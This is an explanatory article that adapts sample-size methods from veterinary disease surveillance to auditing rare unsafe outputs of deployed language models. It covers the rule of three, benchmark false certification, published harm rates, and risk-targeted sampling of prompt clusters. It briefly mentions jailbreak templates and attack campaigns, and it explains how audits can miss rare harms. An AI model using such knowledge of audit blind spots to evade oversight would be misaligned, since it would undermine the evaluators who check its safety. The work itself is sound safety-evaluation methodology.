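# Sampling High-Risk Prompt Clusters to Detect Rare Unsafe Model Outputs: Sample Sizes Predicted by Animal-Disease Surveillance

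## What is the audit problem, and how many outputs must a random sample contain?

A large language model in public use can answer millions of requests a day. Nearly all of its answers are harmless, but a small share are unsafe. For example, the model might give unsafe advice to a suicidal user or help someone plan a crime. An auditor, either on the developer's staff or independent, wants to know about that small share but has time to read perhaps three thousand outputs. The auditor has to choose which outputs to read and then work out what can be concluded from them about all the outputs nobody read.

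Veterinary services face the same problem with livestock. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives two typical examples: a country that imports live animals asks for tests on a sample of the shipment, and a country that has had an outbreak wants to regain its official disease-free status. Testing every animal is rarely practical, so epidemiologists have worked out how many to test and what they can conclude if all the results are negative. Some of their formulas cover risk-based sampling, in which inspectors test more animals from the herds most likely to carry the disease. Similarly, auditors of a language model can read more outputs from the kinds of request that most often produce unsafe ones.

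| Animal-disease surveillance | Audit of a language model |
|---|---|
| Herd | Prompt cluster: a group of similar requests, such as one topic or one template |
| Animal | Output |
| Diagnostic test | Judge, human or model, who labels an output harmful or harmless |
| Infected | Harmful |

The formulas in their simplest form assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the sampled outputs are independent. A simple random draw from a very large log satisfies the second assumption. Similarity between outputs in a prompt cluster starts to matter when the auditor deliberately samples several from the same cluster.

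### A threshold fixed in advance

Every calculation of this kind starts from a design prevalence, the harm rate that the audit must be able to detect. The guide to epiR, a package of epidemiological functions for the statistical language R, defines it as a fixed value for testing a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the disease is present at the design prevalence or above. If enough animals test negative, the investigator rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the prevalence is lower. Because someone chooses the design prevalence, it has no margin of error and is unrelated to how common the disease really is.

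The choice of design prevalence depends on the consequences of missing a problem. In *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, APHIS, advises inspectors to set the threshold low enough to catch an infection before it does serious damage. For a model with ten million outputs a day, a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000 means that up to a thousand harmful outputs a day could go undetected, because the audit isn't designed to detect lower rates. That may be tolerable if the outputs are rude, but it is hard to defend if they give instructions on suicide.

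Audit sensitivity is the probability that the audit finds at least one harmful output if harm is present at the design prevalence. (The veterinary term is surveillance sensitivity.) The auditor can calculate it before anyone reads any outputs, because it depends only on the plan.

These definitions give "freedom from disease" a narrower meaning than the phrase suggests. The epiR guide notes that a more correct name would be the probability that prevalence is below the design prevalence. Proving that a population is free of disease would require a perfect test of every member. A model audit can prove even less, because the model keeps producing outputs after the audit ends. It can support a claim such as "harmful outputs made up less than 1 in 1,000 of the traffic we sampled, at 95% confidence".

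The probability that the model's harm rate is below the threshold is not the same as the 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. An auditor who starts from even odds and finds nothing in an audit with 95% sensitivity ends about 95% sure that the rate is below the threshold. An auditor who starts 90% sure that the harm is there ends only 69% sure that the rate is below the threshold after the same result. Both figures use a simplification from veterinary practice, which assumes that a population below the threshold always tests clean.

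### Finding, bounding and estimating

An audit can try to find at least one harmful output, to bound the harm rate, or to estimate it. People often confuse these aims, but they differ greatly in the effort and the sample they require.

Finding one case puts the fewest restrictions on sampling. A developer who needs an example of a failure in order to fix it can search wherever the failure seems likely and stop after finding one. Bounding the rate means showing, with a given confidence, that it lies below some figure. For this, the auditor must know how the sample was drawn, because finding no harm in an easily sampled part of the traffic bounds the rate only in that part. The auditor can still state a bound after finding a harmful output, but it will be higher. The 95% upper bound is about 1 in 1,000 if none of 3,000 random outputs is harmful, and about 1 in 630 if one is.

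Estimating the rate requires a far larger sample than finding a single case. In a worked example from Stevenson, investigators expect about 15% of a cattle population to have antibodies to brucellosis, and want to be 95% confident that their estimate falls within a fifth of the true value. They need to sample 545 cattle, compared with 19 for a 95% chance of finding at least one animal with antibodies. The ratio is similar when the target is rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and about 960,000 to estimate the rate to within a fifth with 95% confidence.

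In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) produced an estimate on that scale. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, looking for conversations that might leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions out of keeping with their own values. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality. An interval that narrow required roughly 700 positive conversations, and at such a low rate, finding that many meant classifying more than a million. They consider the figure a probable lower bound, because people who act on bad advice seldom return to the chat to report it.

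### The size of a random sample

The sample size for finding one case follows from a short argument. Suppose a share p of all outputs is harmful. An output drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 - p. If the auditor draws n outputs independently, all of them are harmless with probability (1 - p)^n, so the audit sensitivity is

1 - (1 - p)^n.

Set this equal to the confidence the auditor wants, and solve for n by taking logarithms:

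n = ln(1 - confidence) / ln(1 - p).

For 95% confidence and p = 1 in 100, the numerator is ln(0.05), or -2.996, and the denominator is ln(0.99), or -0.01005. The quotient is 298.1, so the auditor rounds up to 299 outputs.

When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p. Rounding 2.996 to 3 then simplifies the formula to n = 3/p, called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983. Its main use is in reverse. If n independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n.

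| Design prevalence | Outputs for 95% confidence | Outputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

An auditor who can read 3,000 outputs can therefore test for harms as rare as 1 in 1,000 outputs, but no rarer. With the same sample, audit sensitivity falls to 26% for a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs and to 3% for one that occurs in 1 in 100,000.

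The formula does not include the number of outputs that the model produced. In an APHIS example, an inspector who wants to detect a 10% prevalence with a test that catches 86% of infected animals needs to sample 33 animals whether the unit holds 1,000 or 100,000, because the bigger unit also holds a hundred times as many infected animals. Population size matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the population, and even then the reduction in sample size is modest. In an example from the epiR guide, knowing that a region has just 500 herds reduces the sample from 66 to 63.

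This convenience disappears if the auditor sets the threshold as a number of cases. To detect 10 infected animals with the same test, an inspector must sample 59 out of 200, or 300 out of 1,000, about 30% each time. The same arithmetic applies to harms so severe that even a few cases would be a disaster. If ten million outputs contain ten such cases, the auditor must read about 2.6 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one, even with a perfect judge.

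The customary 95% confidence level may also be too low for an auditor who runs many tests. APHIS points out that an inspector who samples a hundred shipments a month at 95% should expect up to five misses a month, and recommends 99% where sampling is that frequent. Similarly, an auditor who tests a model for twenty kinds of harm at 95% should expect one miss if all twenty are present at their thresholds. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more outputs.

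### What existing benchmarks can certify

Most published safety testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts that researchers wrote or gathered to provoke a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the arithmetic above to eight of them, including the adversarial collections StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520). Two of the eight measure something else. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, from which Kaur used a subset of 2,100 questions. Kaur deliberately simplifies by putting all eight on one scale, arguing that people cite them all to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

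Kaur's central quantity is the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output in the test. It equals one minus the audit sensitivity. The table shows it as a percentage for several numbers of prompts.

| True harm rate | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
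| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 60.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

At a harm rate of 1 in 100, all of the eight benchmarks except XSTest have the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, none of them has enough prompts. A model with that lower rate would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT 73% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench establishes an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories report this bound instead of stating only that they saw no harmful outputs.

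False certification measures a clean result against a single hypothesis. Kaur also considers how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, that the model has harm rate p and that it has half that rate. This comparison is arguably fairer for language models, whose harm rate is seldom exactly zero, but it is also more demanding. With 520 prompts and p = 1 in 1,000, a clean run is 0.77 times as probable on the worse hypothesis as on the better one, so the odds hardly change. Halving the odds of the worse hypothesis takes about 1.39/p prompts, which is 1,386 at 1 in 1,000 and 138,629 at 1 in 100,000. Kaur supposes that no laboratory can run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one category. On that assumption, no laboratory can run enough prompts for a clean result to halve the odds when the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

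The boundary depends on the assumptions, and rises to about 4.6 in 100,000 if the evidence has to shift the odds tenfold. Kaur bases the required shift on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay should require a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

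Kaur argues that for common harms, a benchmark run with no failures is strong evidence, stronger than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong. Both results then favour the hypothesis of a lower harm rate, because the hypothesis of a higher rate predicts about five failures. For rare harms, the two results favour opposite hypotheses and the single failure is stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.7 at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 26 at 1 in 10,000.

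Benchmark prompts also differ from what users type, and adding more of them would not fix this. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score computed from word frequencies, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. Finding no unsafe outputs in one population of prompts does not limit the possible harm rate in another unless something links the two, because the harm may come from requests that users make constantly but the benchmark almost never includes. However, the real queries represent ordinary use, and the benchmarks may well be closer to what deliberate attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts.

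An auditor who draws at random from the deployment log escapes this difficulty for the traffic that the log covers. The sample sizes stay the same, and for rare harms they stay out of reach. Kaur's suggested way out is a procedure that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply on each trial. In an invented but instructive case, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. (The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends.)

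### Harm rates in deployment

The relevant rows of these tables depend on how often deployed models cause harm, and until recently outsiders had little data on this. Kaur examined nine public documents on leading models, dated 2023 to 2025, and found only one measure with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials.

OpenAI has since published much better figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model rewrite the last reply, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They then checked the forecasts by measuring 20 categories of misbehaviour in actual traffic. The table shows some of the measured rates for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and the random sample size needed for each.

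| Category | Rate per 100,000 replies | Random outputs for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 930 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 2,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 4,700 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 7,700 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 19,000 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 65,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 81,000 |

The rates count outputs that an AI judge flagged. They cover only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business customers, API use and conversations with attached files. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, so last year's rate is a poor guide for setting this year's threshold.

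OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about 8.6 harassment violations, 70 sexual-content violations and 20 unsafe replies on mental health per 100,000 turns. The harassment figure is far below GPT-5.4's, while the mental-health figure is about four times GPT-5.4's 5.2. Some of the difference may come from measurement, since OpenAI has kept revising its graders and simulation. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, which they note would mean about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

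Two other kinds of published figures would mislead an auditor who used them as harm rates. One is the failure rate on prompts that developers picked for their difficulty. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about sexual content, but Williams and colleagues measured the same failure in only 0.11% of real replies, about a sixtieth as often. The other is the frequency of risky requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those percentages describe what users wrote, and most of the replies may have been safe. OpenAI compares detecting such rare cases to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, so the judge's errors matter more as the harm gets rarer.

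Williams and colleagues also set, in effect, a design prevalence for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet named. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 traffic, they registered a prediction that no new kind would occur at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold", which was 2.86 in 100,000 for a sample of about 700,000 conversations. By the rule of three, a sample that large could detect a rate as low as 0.43 in 100,000. Their threshold is nearly seven times higher because they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours while keeping the total risk of a miss at 5%. They found none. This conclusion depends on the assumption that ten occurrences are enough for detection, which has so far been tested only on one fairly common behaviour that the method would have caught in an earlier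 model.

The published rates for most of these categories range from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. A design prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for fabricated facts or sexual content, and an audit of 3,000 random outputs can test for it. That threshold would be nearly useless for self-harm because it is 27 times the rate OpenAI measured, so the audit would probably find nothing whether or not something had gone wrong. The more serious categories need thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which require random samples of 30,000 to 300,000 outputs. Even with the developer's own data, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's limit in its experiments was behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample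 of one million.

A random sample of 3,000 GPT-5.4 outputs would have had roughly a 10% chance of including a self-harm violation. Much of the sample would also have come from the kinds of conversations where little goes wrong. On Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for the kind of harm they studied in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use.

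## How does sampling high-risk herds reduce the number of tests?

When risk is this uneven, an auditor who concentrates on the riskier conversations is more likely to find something harmful in each one. But the sample then no longer represents the traffic, so the auditor needs another way to work out what finding nothing harmful implies about the traffic as a whole.

Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, introduced a way to quantify evidence from unrepresentative samples in animal-disease surveillance. Until then, epidemiologists analysed representative surveys statistically and relied on qualitative judgement for other kinds of evidence. The method uses a scenario tree, a diagram of every route by which inspectors could detect infection in a single animal or herd.

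*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of such a tree. Category nodes split the population into groups with different risks. Infection nodes give the probability that a member of each group is infected, and detection nodes give the probability that the test detects the infection. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance of that route. Adding the results for all routes that end in a positive test gives the chance that one sampled animal tests positive if the disease is present at the design prevalence.

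### From relative risk to sample size

The simplest tree has one risk factor, which divides outputs into a high-risk group and a low-risk group. The auditor needs to know the share s of all outputs that come from the high-risk group and the relative risk RR, which is the probability of harm in the high-risk group divided by the probability in the low-risk group.

A relative risk is only a ratio, so the next step ties it to the overall harm rate. If the low-risk group has a risk of 1 and the high-risk group a risk of RR, the population average is RR × s + 1 - s. Dividing each group's risk by this average gives its adjusted risk:

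adjusted risk of the high-risk group = RR / (RR × s + 1 - s)

adjusted risk of the low-risk group = 1 / (RR × s + 1 - s).

The two adjusted risks keep the same ratio, but their average over the population is now 1. In an example on RDocumentation, a website with manuals for R packages, 10% of animals live in an area with a relative risk of 5. The adjusted risks are 3.6 there and 0.7 elsewhere. The method works the same way for any number of groups.

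Multiplying a group's adjusted risk by the design prevalence gives its effective probability of infection, which is the infection rate the group would have if the rate in the whole population were exactly the design prevalence. Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, give an example from surveillance for a fatal brain disease of deer. If the design prevalence is 1% and 5% of the animals are high-risk, with a relative risk of 5, the effective probability is 4.2% for high-risk animals and 0.83% for the rest.

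The effective probability then replaces the design prevalence in the formula for a random sample. If the auditor reads n outputs from a group with effective probability p, and the judge catches a share Se of harmful outputs, the sensitivity of that part of the audit is

1 - (1 - p × Se)^n.

The whole audit misses the harm only if every part of it does. For independent parts with sensitivities S1, S2 and so on, the combined audit sensitivity is therefore

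1 - (1 - S1) × (1 - S2) × ...

Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs come from high-risk prompt clusters, that these outputs are ten times as likely to be harmful as the rest, that the design prevalence is 0.1%, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The average relative risk across all outputs is 10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.45, so the adjusted risks are 10 / 1.45 = 6.9 for high-risk outputs and 1 / 1.45 = 0.69 for the rest. Multiplying these by the design prevalence gives effective probabilities of harm of 0.69% and 0.069%. For 95% audit sensitivity, an auditor who reads only high-risk outputs needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 - 0.0069) = 433 outputs, while an auditor who samples at random from all outputs needs 2,995.

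With the same figures, reading 300 high-risk outputs gives a sensitivity of 87%, and reading 1,000 low-risk outputs gives 50%. Together they give 94%, because the chance that both samples miss is 0.13 × 0.50. Reading another 100 high-risk outputs instead of the 1,000 low-risk ones would have given the same result, so each high-risk output is worth ten low-risk ones. It is worth only 6.9 random ones, because a random sample already includes some high-risk outputs.

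Most real programmes test both high-risk and low-risk groups, so Ausvet's online sample-size calculator, *Simple risk-based surveillance*, also has an input for the proportion of tests that will go to the high-risk group. If the auditor in the example splits the sample evenly between the two groups, the total rises from 433 tests to about 790. If only 5% of the sample comes from the high-risk group, the same as its share of the traffic, the auditor needs as many tests as with random sampling across all traffic.

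Sampling high-risk clusters reduces the number of outputs needed to find a harmful one and to bound the overall harm rate, but the bound is only as reliable as the assumed relative risk. In the example, the high-risk clusters produce about 34% of all harmful outputs. The other 66% come from clusters that the auditor with 433 outputs never reads, so the auditor can infer their harm rate only from the assumed tenfold relative risk.

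### The limit on the saving

At low harm rates, sampling the high-risk group reduces the number of tests by a factor almost exactly equal to that group's adjusted risk. The adjusted risk cannot exceed RR, because RR is at least 1 and so the denominator of the formula, RR × s + 1 - s, is also at least 1. It also cannot exceed 1/s, because the denominator is at least RR × s. The adjusted risk reaches 1/s when the high-risk group contains all the harm. If that group makes up a fifth of the traffic, its harm rate is then five times the average.

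The table shows how many times smaller the sample becomes if the auditor reads only high-risk outputs.

| High-risk share | RR = 2 | RR = 5 | RR = 10 | RR = 100 | Ceiling (1/share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Sampling a high-risk group greatly reduces the number of tests only when the group is small and contains much of the harm. When the group is large, a better risk factor hardly helps. If the group makes up 50% of the population, raising the relative risk from 10 to 100 cuts the sample by less than a tenth. On Claude.ai, an auditor who left out software development would sample from the other 60% of the traffic. Even if software conversations carried no risk, this would reduce the sample by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

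Some combinations of inputs are also impossible. A group with a 1% share and a relative risk of 100 has an adjusted risk of about 50, so a design prevalence above 2% would imply that more than 100% of its members are infected. Ausvet's *Simple 2-stage risk-based surveillance*, a calculator for sampling herds and then animals within them, stops with an error message when this happens. Harmful outputs are usually too rare for this to matter when sampling individual outputs, but it could matter for whole prompt clusters if the auditor sets the design prevalence as the share of clusters with at least some harm.

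### Two cattle diseases in Switzerland

Switzerland has been free of two viral cattle diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis and enzootic bovine leucosis, since 1994, and runs blood-test surveys every year to demonstrate this. The surveys must have a 99% chance of detecting either disease if 0.2% of herds have it, which requires testing more than 2,200 randomly chosen farms. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling to substantiate freedom*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) calculated how much targeting high-risk herds would reduce the number of farms tested and the cost.

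They chose the risk factors from the literature and from discussions with national experts, keeping only those they could look up for each of the country's 52,176 cattle farms. That left five factors for rhinotracheitis and three for leucosis. Because the diseases were absent, there were no Swiss cases to estimate relative risks from, so they sent a questionnaire to 15 experts in veterinary epidemiology, virology and public health. Each expert could give any minimum, most likely and maximum value. In a second round, the experts saw the median answers from the first and could revise their own. The table gives the second-round medians, with the minimum and maximum in brackets.

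| Risk factor | Share of farms | Relative risk, rhinotracheitis | Relative risk, leucosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with other herds on summer pastures or at cattle shows | 40.1% | 4 (2–6) | not used |
| Summer pasture shared with other herds | 39.8% | not used | 1.5 (1–3) |
| More cattle arriving than the median for farms of that size | 28.6% | 4 (2–6) | 2 (1–3) |
| More than 21 other cattle farms within 1 km | 12.3% | 2 (1–3) | not used |
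| Within 5 km of the border and near a larger road | 10.0% | 4 (2–6) | not used |
| Imported cattle | 0.2% | 4 (2–6) | 4 (1.5–5) |

Five yes-or-no factors divide the farms into 32 groups, and three divide them into eight. In theory, testing only the farms with every factor would be very efficient. Depending on the true relative risks, 21 to 58 farms would be enough for rhinotracheitis and 208 to 486 for leucosis.

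There were not enough of these farms. Only 40 had all three factors for leucosis, and only one had all five for rhinotracheitis. If the five factors occurred independently, about 3 farms in a million would have all of them, which is the product of the five percentages. The expected number among 52,176 farms would then be 0.15. The most informative group in a tree with many factors is nearly always tiny. Auditors of a popular model would have more to sample, since a group as rare as one farm in 52,176 would contain almost 200 of the model's outputs a day if it produced ten million daily.

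Blickenstorfer and colleagues combined random and targeted sampling because the riskiest farms might all lie in a few regions, and the experts might be wrong about the risks. They began with a random sample large enough for 90% sensitivity, then added farms, starting with the riskiest groups, until the targeted part also reached 90%. Each part has a 10% chance of missing the disease, so both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the risk estimates proved worthless, the random part would still provide 90% sensitivity.

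For the targeted part, they ran the model 1,000 times with relative risks drawn from the experts' ranges, and chose a sample large enough to reach 90% sensitivity in 95% of the runs.

| | Rhinotracheitis | Leucosis |
|---|---|---|
| Farms in a purely random survey | 2,259 | 2,243 |
| Random farms in the combined survey | 1,158 | 1,150 |
| Targeted farms in the combined survey | 83 | 600 |
| Total farms in the combined survey | 1,241 | 1,750 |
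| Reduction in farms | 45% | 22% |
| Cost of the random survey | €964,800 | €955,900 |
| Cost of the combined survey | €580,600 | €880,100 |
| Reduction in cost | 40% | 8% |

For rhinotracheitis, 83 targeted farms could replace about 1,100 randomly chosen ones. For leucosis, 600 targeted farms were needed to replace almost the same number. Blickenstorfer and colleagues attribute the difference to rhinotracheitis having more risk factors, higher relative risks, and more farms in the riskiest groups.

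The farms in the two samples differed greatly in risk. For rhinotracheitis, 80 of the 83 farms came from a group with every risk factor except imported cattle. Multiplying the most likely values gives these farms a relative risk of 128 compared with a farm that has no risk factors, and an adjusted risk of about 21. For leucosis, the survey included all 100 farms with imported cattle and then had to take 500 more from a group of 10,439 that had the other two factors. These 500 farms have a relative risk of only 3 and an adjusted risk of about 1.9, so each counted as slightly less than two random farms.

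Costs fell by a smaller percentage than the number of farms because inspectors test every animal over two years old, and the riskier farms have bigger herds. Blickenstorfer and colleagues budgeted for 30 animals on a targeted farm and 20 on a random one. For leucosis, the number of blood samples therefore fell by only 8%, from 44,860 to 41,160. Updating the risk factors each year added about €3,100 to the planning costs, which hardly affected the total. Similarly, if high-risk conversations took longer to read than ordinary ones, an auditor's total reading time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of conversations.

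These savings are calculated, and there was little evidence to check them against. Blickenstorfer and colleagues looked at three Swiss farms that had an outbreak of rhinotracheitis in 2009. All three had at least one of the risk factors, and one had four. That all three had at least one is weak evidence, because 60% of all Swiss cattle farms did, so three farms picked at random would all have one about 22% of the time. The farm with four factors is stronger evidence, but it is a single farm. The few leucosis cases since eradication were too poorly documented for even this check.

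The study also did not establish whether the risk factors overlap. About 40% of farms had none of the five factors for rhinotracheitis, compared with the 34% expected if the factors were independent, so the factors tend to occur together. If the experts judged each factor separately, part of the risk they assigned to one factor may be due to another, and multiplying the two risks would count that part twice.

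Meletis and colleagues explain that such checks are hard because surveillance in a country without the disease yields only true negatives and false positives, which contain no information about what makes infection more likely. Where the disease is still present, analysts can estimate the effect of risk factors from the infected herds. Most auditors of language models are in this second position, because deployed models produce harmful outputs in most of the categories that OpenAI has measured.

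### Ranking farms one by one

With enough data, inspectors can estimate the risk for each farm instead of for a few broad groups. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues, 2011) did this for sheep farms in Devon, England, after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. One model estimated each farm's chance of catching the infection on each day, based on its distance from known infected farms and the number of sheep and cattle on both. A second model estimated the chance that an infection would have escaped notice. Together, the models predicted that about 11 infected farms had gone undetected.

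Testing farms in order of estimated risk reached 95% sensitivity after 184 farms, compared with an average of 945 for random selection. This was a demanding comparison, because the random sample came only from farms within 10 km of a known infection. At 50 farms a day, inspectors would reach the last infected farm in the sample after an average of 2.8 days with targeting, compared with 18.4 days with random selection.

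The fivefold figure assumes that the models estimate every farm's risk correctly, although targeting still beat random selection when Handel and colleagues kept correct estimates for only a fifth of the farms. A model that ranks the farms correctly but exaggerates the differences between them will still pick the best sample, and will overstate that sample's sensitivity. If all farms have the same risk and equally good testing costs the same on each, ranking them brings no benefit.

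### How European regulators use the method

Meletis and colleagues call scenario trees the current reference method for supporting claims that a population is free from infection. They attribute the trees' popularity partly to practical reasons, such as being able to run them in a spreadsheet. Alternatives include Bayesian networks and simulations, which can represent more complicated surveillance, and a model that predicts the infection status of individual herds from repeated tests. The standard tree assumes that the surveillance system as a whole produces no false positives, because inspectors follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

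The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses scenario trees to decide whether countries have tested enough animals. To be officially recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, an EU country must show that its tests each year had a 95% chance of detecting the disease if its prevalence exceeded 0.1%. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised* (Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues, 2024) assessed one such claim. It estimated the relative risks from about 5 million EU tests, which had found 6,734 cases. Scrapie was 1.61 times as common in animals that had died or been culled as in those slaughtered for food (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.18). It was 1.19 times as common in sheep as in goats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

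Using these figures reduces the number of tests needed in Slovenia by almost nothing. About 97% of the older sheep and goats that die there each year belong to the higher-risk group, because few farmers send old animals to slaughterhouses. The number of tests can therefore fall by a factor of at most 1/0.97, or 1.03. The scenario tree is still useful for combining results from four groups that Slovenia tested at very different rates, from about a quarter of dead goats to every slaughtered animal. Di Piazza and colleagues concluded that Slovenia had tested enough animals in every year from 2016 to 2023, provided that the test detects at least 90% of infected animals. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic to be recognised* (Di Piazza, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2023) used the same method a year earlier. EFSA has also applied scenario trees to bird flu, in *Vaccination of poultry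 against highly pathogenic avian influenza*.

Surveillance for chronic wasting disease, a brain disease of deer, shows that a plan can overestimate the risk in its high-risk groups. Eight northern European countries tested 155,660 deer, moose and reindeer between September 2017 and February 2022, and found 31 cases. The plan assumed that animals in the high-risk groups, which included sick animals and those found dead, would be ten times as likely to have the disease as healthy hunted ones. Koutsoumanis and colleagues found a ratio of about 5.6. They attribute the shortfall to road kill, which the plan had counted as high-risk. The three countries with cases had tested 11,251 animals killed on roads and found the disease in none of them. Without road kill, the ratio rises to 12.4.

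This weakens some of the reassuring results. Koutsoumanis and colleagues calculate that Poland's tests had a 96% chance of detecting the disease if 1% of the animals in one of the country's 16 sampling areas had it. That figure assumes a relative risk of 5, but road kill was the largest of Poland's high-risk groups, and they suggest a relative risk of 2 for samples made up mostly of road kill. The true chance of detection was therefore probably lower.

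Most countries also failed to focus their tests on the high-risk groups. Latvia tested 3,087 animals, but only 217 were high-risk. Its estimated sensitivity was 24%, partly for this reason and partly because it spread the tests over 240 areas. Koutsoumanis and colleagues suspect that countries prioritized reaching the required total of 3,000 animals, which was easiest to do by testing healthy ones. An audit plan that sets only a total number of outputs to read would create the same incentive.

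Risk-based surveillance can save a great deal of money, but misusing it can lead to serious errors or make surveillance more expensive, according to a manual from the UN's food and agriculture agency (FAO, 2014). In EFSA's latest advice on BSE, or mad cow disease, *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of narrowing the EU's testing. They used a model of past cases rather than a scenario tree, and found that the EU could limit routine testing to cattle that die or that farmers kill on the farm, with or without those sent for emergency slaughter. With a minimum age of 60 months, this would cut the number of tests by 34% and still detect 95% to 98% of the cases that the present system would find. With a minimum age of 72 months, it would cut tests by 51% and detect 89% to 97%.

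International guidelines go further and target only cattle with clinical signs of BSE. Nielsen and colleagues asked experts to judge, from the clinical records of 55 cases found in the EU and UK since 2015, which animals such a system would have selected. The experts agreed that it would have selected 5% of the animals and missed 51%, but disagreed about the other 44%, so it might have caught between 5% and 49% of the cases. The records were often poor, which explains much of the disagreement. But farmers and vets had reported none of the EU's cases from the previous ten years as suspected BSE.

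## What does correlation within a prompt cluster do to the sample size?

The formulas so far assume that sampled outputs are independent, but harmful outputs tend to come in groups. If a jailbreak template (wording meant to make a model ignore its rules) works for one request, it will probably work for others, while thousands of other templates never work.

If the auditor draws outputs independently from all the traffic, this grouping does not change the chance of finding a case. Suppose that all clusters are the same size, that 1% of them are affected, meaning that they produce some harm, and that 10% of the outputs in affected clusters are harmful. Each random draw then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the auditor needs 2,995 outputs, the same number as if the harm were spread evenly over every cluster. Two draws may come from the same cluster, but this does not change the number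 needed, because the first draw does not influence the second.

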